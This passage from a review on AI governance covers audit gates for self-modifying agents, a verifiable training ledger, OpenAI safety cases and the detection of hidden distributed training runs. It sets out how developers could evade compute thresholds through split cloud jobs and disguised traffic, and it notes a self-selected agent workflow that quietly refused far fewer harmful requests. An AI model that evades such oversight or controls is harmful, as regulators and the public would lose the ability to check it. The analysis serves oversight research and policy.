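If a system can also rewrite g, the auditor needs a rule for changing g, and then a rule for changing that rule. At some point there has to be a part the system can't modify. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes an agent whose underlying model doesn't change. The agent may write new operating rules for itself, but it can't edit the evaluator, the stored test cases, the gate that approves new rules or the record of approvals. A new rule stays provisional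 until replayed cases or a trial period show that it helps without making the agent worse elsewhere.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes storing an agent's rules in the same log as its actions. Each self-modification is then a logged event that an operator can undo, or leave out of a replay to see where the agent's behaviour diverged. The paper argues that this would make self-improvement easier to audit but does not test this claim on a self-improving agent.

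Approval gates depend on the quality of their tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that modifies itself, keeps a change only after testing it on benchmarks. AFlow also selected its workflow by performance on coding problems, and the workflow it chose refused far fewer harmful requests. That workflow would have passed a gate that measured only coding performance. A refusal test would have caught the problem, but only if someone had thought to include one.

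A separate audit of each new tool can help. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, built a system that writes its own programs for detecting dangerous actions. With two of the models they used, more than 20% of these programs contained security flaws at first. An auditing agent reduced the share of flawed programs from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for finance tasks with GPT-4o. A language model decided which programs were flawed, so the figures leave out any flaws it missed.

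### SciCheck's blueprint

Researchers developing a new model face a simpler version of the problem, because they change the architecture and settings many times before they find a combination that works. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if these researchers had to commit to a procedure at the start, they would have to either choose one before knowing what works or write a specification too vague to guarantee anything.

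With SciCheck, the scientist first agrees only on what can be fixed at the start, such as the dataset and the goal the finished model must meet. The scientist then explores freely without recording anything. When a candidate is ready, the scientist posts a blueprint on a tamper-evident ledger, giving the exact data, architecture, settings and training procedure. The run that the verifier will check begins only after this posting. If the verifier rejects the run, or the model falls short of the goal, the scientist goes back to exploring and later posts a new blueprint. The ledger keeps every posted attempt and its verdict. Nguyen and colleagues tested the checks but have not yet built the ledger.

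In the extended notation, φ may change during exploration but stays fixed in the verified run, so ordinary replay works. The same approach could work for a meta-learned optimizer that its developer freezes before using it to train a model. It is less suited to an agent that learns from every customer, because the operator would have to freeze the agent for each audit.

Nguyen and colleagues state that SciCheck does not verify how the scientist arrived at the blueprint. Suppose a scientist tries 20 candidates that each have a true accuracy of 80%, and chance moves each test score by about one percentage point. The best of the 20 will score about 81.9% on average. If the scientist posts that candidate, the verifier will confirm that the run was honest, even though the score is inflated. Testing the model on data that nobody had seen before the blueprint was posted would correct the score.

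A dishonest scientist could also use the exploration to find a random seed that produces a flawed model. The replay would still match, because the blueprint would state the seed. Choosing the seed by a joint coin toss after the scientist posts the rest of the blueprint would prevent this, but the scientist could still look for an architecture that makes the flaw likely.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

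AI companies now have to decide how much a system may change before someone reviews it again. CNA reports that in September 2026 several AI executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for slower development because they feared that systems could improve on their own and humans could lose control of them.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

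OpenAI also says that frontier models should train without live internet access. The restriction is meant to contain the models, but it could make audits easier too, because a model in training could not download tools or instructions that are missing from the record.

These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its controls. It says that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review or oversee its decisions, but neither is an outside auditor. A review also covers only the version that the reviewers examined. For a system that keeps editing its memory or tools, the safety case would have to specify which changes may take effect without another review, and who checks that the system makes no other changes without review.

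## Can outsiders detect a distributed training run?

Safety cases, like all the checks described so far, depend on the developer admitting to training a model. A developer who wants to avoid the rules won't announce the run, commit to its data or let an auditor install anything. Regulators then have to find the run from outside by looking for its hardware, electricity use, network traffic or the people involved.

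### Why the rules count operations

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, so several rules use the amount of computation in its training as a substitute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. Large runs need buildings and power that outsiders can see, governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and operations are countable. A common estimate of the total is

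operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, therefore took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Rahman compares three thresholds, one proposed and two in law:

- **10²⁴ operations.** Scher and colleagues (2025) propose an international agreement that would ban training above this level. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors.
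- **10²⁵ operations.** Above this level, the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to carry out safety evaluations.
- **10²⁶ operations.** California's SB 53 requires developers above this level to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. In practice, regulators have counted on large runs being too big to hide. Kryś and colleagues report that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and a site using that much power shows up in satellite images and electricity records. By contrast, sixteen H100s, at 700 watts each, use about as much power as nine households.

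Working alone at 40% of its top speed with 8-bit numbers, a cluster of 16 H100s would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations in two years, just under the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. But low-communication training lets several small clusters train one model together, so two of them could pass the limit. A connection of less than 100 megabits per second between them is enough, which is thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

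Cloud companies can look for signs of AI training in how customers use processors. Ansari cites software that recognised training with 95% accuracy when providers cooperated, but nobody had systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), low-communication methods can make each machine's activity look like ordinary computing.

### One owner or many

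Kryś and colleagues distinguish runs with one owner from runs with many contributors, and this difference affects how easily a government can find and stop a run. A company that links its own data centres usually wants more electricity than one location can supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A regulator could see such sites and would know whom to question.

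An open run with many contributors is also easy to find, because its organisers have to advertise for participants. Stopping it may be harder. If one organisation coordinates the machines, a government can order that organisation to stop. But in a peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate with each other and keep training when some leave. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training network had become fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for it.

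Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors for training but only a few to run afterwards. A government that failed to detect and stop the training would then have to monitor far more places to control the model's use.

The hardest run to detect would be unannounced and have one owner and many small sites. The owner might not even need its own hardware. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies and each sees only a small job. The name comes from the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, could have appeared as 58 separate runs of 10²² each. Cloud companies could look for rented clusters that regularly exchange data, but they would have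 to share information about their customers. The developer could also vary the timing of the exchanges.

### How much would evasion cost?

Rahman simulated a well-funded developer who buys hardware and keeps every site below the 16-processor limit. The sites have consumer internet connections of 100 megabits per second. The simulation covers only initial training, the hardest stage to distribute, and allows about two years for it.

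The time limit comes from an economic argument. If chips, methods and budgets improve quickly, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run later. The longest sensible run, in years, is one divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of the three yearly growth factors. Rahman assumes a strict treaty would slow yearly growth to 6% for chips, 50% for methods and 3% for budgets. The logarithms are 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, which add up to 0.493, so the limit is about 2.03 years. At Rahman's growth rates for a world without regulation, the limit would be four and a half months.

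The simulation then makes two deductions from the number of operations:

1. **Losses from distribution.** Copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, compression makes their updates less accurate, and averaging many copies wastes some of the work.
2. **A poor choice of model size.** Small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a small model on far more text than is efficient. A central data centre could reach the same quality with a larger model and fewer operations.

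The thresholds in the table apply after the first deduction, and the last column shows what remains after both.

| Threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in well-allocated central training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, proposed by Scher and colleagues | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵, EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶, SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

In the last row, the processors perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ useful operations. The first deduction reduces this to 10²⁶, and the second to about 2 × 10²⁵. A developer could therefore spend $3.8 billion on hardware and get a model equivalent to one trained with only a fifth of the threshold amount of computation. Rahman considers the second deduction too large for moderately small models, which developers often prefer because they cost less to run.

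These figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could match current frontier models. The paper puts GPT-5's training at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times the adjusted figure for the largest simulated run. The conclusion that a developer could cross the two lower thresholds is more convincing, because crossing them requires much less hardware.

All the results are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B did better than the simulation assumed in several respects, but it used less than 0.5% of the computation of the largest simulated run.

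The supply of text is another problem. Rahman assumes that every run has enough new text and says that the largest runs need tens of trillions of tokens. By the formula above, the run in the last row would need about 235 trillion, roughly 16 times as many as were used to train DeepSeek-V3, a large model from 2024. A developer without that much text would have to repeat some of what they had, which would lower the model's quality further.

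Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers proposed the 10²⁴ threshold, and the paper recommends amending their proposal. The simulator is public, so critics can change its assumptions.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) is more cautious about scale, though it agrees that very large runs over the internet are technically feasible. It reports that going from one group of machines to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a central run.

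But according to the review, open networks are unlikely to gather enough processors to reach the frontier this decade. At the end of 2025, their largest runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest centralized runs. That computation was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Even at those rates, catching up would take more than five years.

Fixed compute thresholds are easier for a distributed run to reach than the scale of frontier training. At its peak, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the EU threshold. Training would use those computers less efficiently.

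### What could expose a hidden run

Rahman rates six countermeasures. The ratings are judgements, not test results:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
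| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Slow internet connections would make evasion much more expensive. In the simulation, a limit of 10 megabits per second raises the cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second, so a government imposing that limit would have to slow nearly everyone's connection. Monitoring is less intrusive but probably ineffective, because each site can operate with less than 40 megabits per second of encrypted traffic and can disguise the timing of that traffic with pauses and random delays.

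Another proposal is to build chips that communicate quickly only within an approved group. Rahman writes that this would directly block distributed training. However, one version Ansari describes would still allow almost 1 gigabyte per second outside the group, about 80 times the connection speed in Rahman's simulation.

**Chip registries.** A registry would track every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. The factory is a good place to start registration because only a few companies make such chips. To confirm a chip's location, trusted servers could send it a coded question and time the reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to go there and back. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone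 extracts the chip's secret key and replies from a machine closer to the server.

The registry would have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI counted AI processors equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The simulated run that crosses the EU threshold needs 544 of them, or one in 29,000. Even the largest run needs less than 0.5% of the total. Location checks can't cover older chips that lack the necessary software, and developers can combine old and new chips in one run.

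**Memory limits.** The proposed agreement defines a reportable cluster only by its speed, so an evader can choose chips with a lot of memory and hold a larger model at each site. Rahman recommends also making clusters reportable if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Evaders would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations would rise by about half, to roughly $46 million, which a large company could still afford. If this isn't enough, Barnett suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, but notes that this would make tracking more intrusive.

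**Whistleblowers.** With more sites, more people know about the run. If each site had a one in 1,000 chance per year of producing a report to the authorities, the chance of at least one report over two years would be 0.4% with two sites, 7% with 34 and over 99.9% with 4,706. Rahman suggests copying a US financial-crime programme that pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Such rewards would work poorly against a foreign government that can intimidate its own staff.

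**Inspections and financial records.** The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities about 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. An inspector who found one training site might find evidence of the others there, but some distributed methods keep working when a site drops out, so inspectors would have to visit several at once. Investigators could also search financial records for chip purchases. Spending billions of dollars on chips is hard to conceal in a market economy, but a $1.6 million purchase attracts little attention.

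These measures seem able to expose a very large private run. They are much weaker against a run of 10²⁴ operations, for which a developer needs only two sites and could tell only a few people. Better training methods will also make small runs more dangerous. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in about two years.

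### Should governments try?

Some critics reject the whole approach. Mueller, in *It's just distributed computing*, argues that AI is a general function of networked computers, so governing AI itself would require total control over data, processors, networks and software. Mueller would regulate particular uses instead. Mueller's earlier paper, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), warns that existing proposals are often either unworkable or concentrate an extraordinary amount of power. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position and accepts that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

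Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even spread across several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases without controlling every computer, and cloud companies can share data about large customers. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls to remain useful, because low-communication training changes how developers use processors but doesn't reduce the number they need.

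This answers Mueller fairly well for the largest models, but it is less convincing for models just above a fixed threshold, which need far fewer processors. The Transformer article also assumes that hidden data centres would need large fibre-optic projects, but Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections. The article does warn that reinforcement learning might make training easier to distribute.

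Restricting decentralised training could also mean losing its benefits. Kryś and colleagues list several possible ones, such as collectively owned models that reduce dependence on a few companies. Hospitals or car owners might contribute private data that they would never hand to an AI developer, and countries could cooperate without sending data abroad. These are mostly hopes so far, since the open models that Kryś and colleagues reviewed performed worse than conventional models of similar size. They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall.

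### What declared data centres could prove to another country

Countries might agree on limits and still distrust each other's reports. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published a design in July 2025 that would let one country check another's computations without seeing its secrets. The design relies on a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, that both sides inspect and guard. It works as follows:

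1. Equipment in the first country's data centres produces commitments to the code, data and results of each computation.
2. That country sends the original material, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. The second country sends its tests, which can also stay secret.
4. Computers at the neutral site confirm that the material matches the commitments, run the tests and release only the verdict.

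The commitments could come from the trusted execution environments in existing AI chips. TEE.fail, published three months later, shows why that is risky when a government owns the machines. Harack and colleagues would have both countries inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously to prevent physical attacks. Alternatively, sealed network devices could record all traffic, much as in the later proposal for sampled proofs of frontier training. Both countries could build these devices together from simpler chips, perhaps within months, but nobody knows what installing them everywhere would cost.

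If an automatic test gave an unclear result, human assessors could examine the material at the neutral site and report only yes or no. Because their memories can't be wiped afterwards like a computer's, the assessors might, in extreme cases, have to live in isolation for years.

Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. Securing the neutral site against governments is a major obstacle, and they know of no robust public solution. Ansari estimates that counting operations on the chip itself would take longer, with 18 months to four years of development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

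The design assumes that decentralised training will work almost as well as central training, so small data centres would need monitoring too. It can't test sites that a country doesn't declare, so for those Harack and colleagues rely on satellite images, intelligence agencies and records of chip and power purchases. Barnett notes that even an honest country would struggle to prove it had no hidden processors, especially if it refused to let rivals inspect its military sites.
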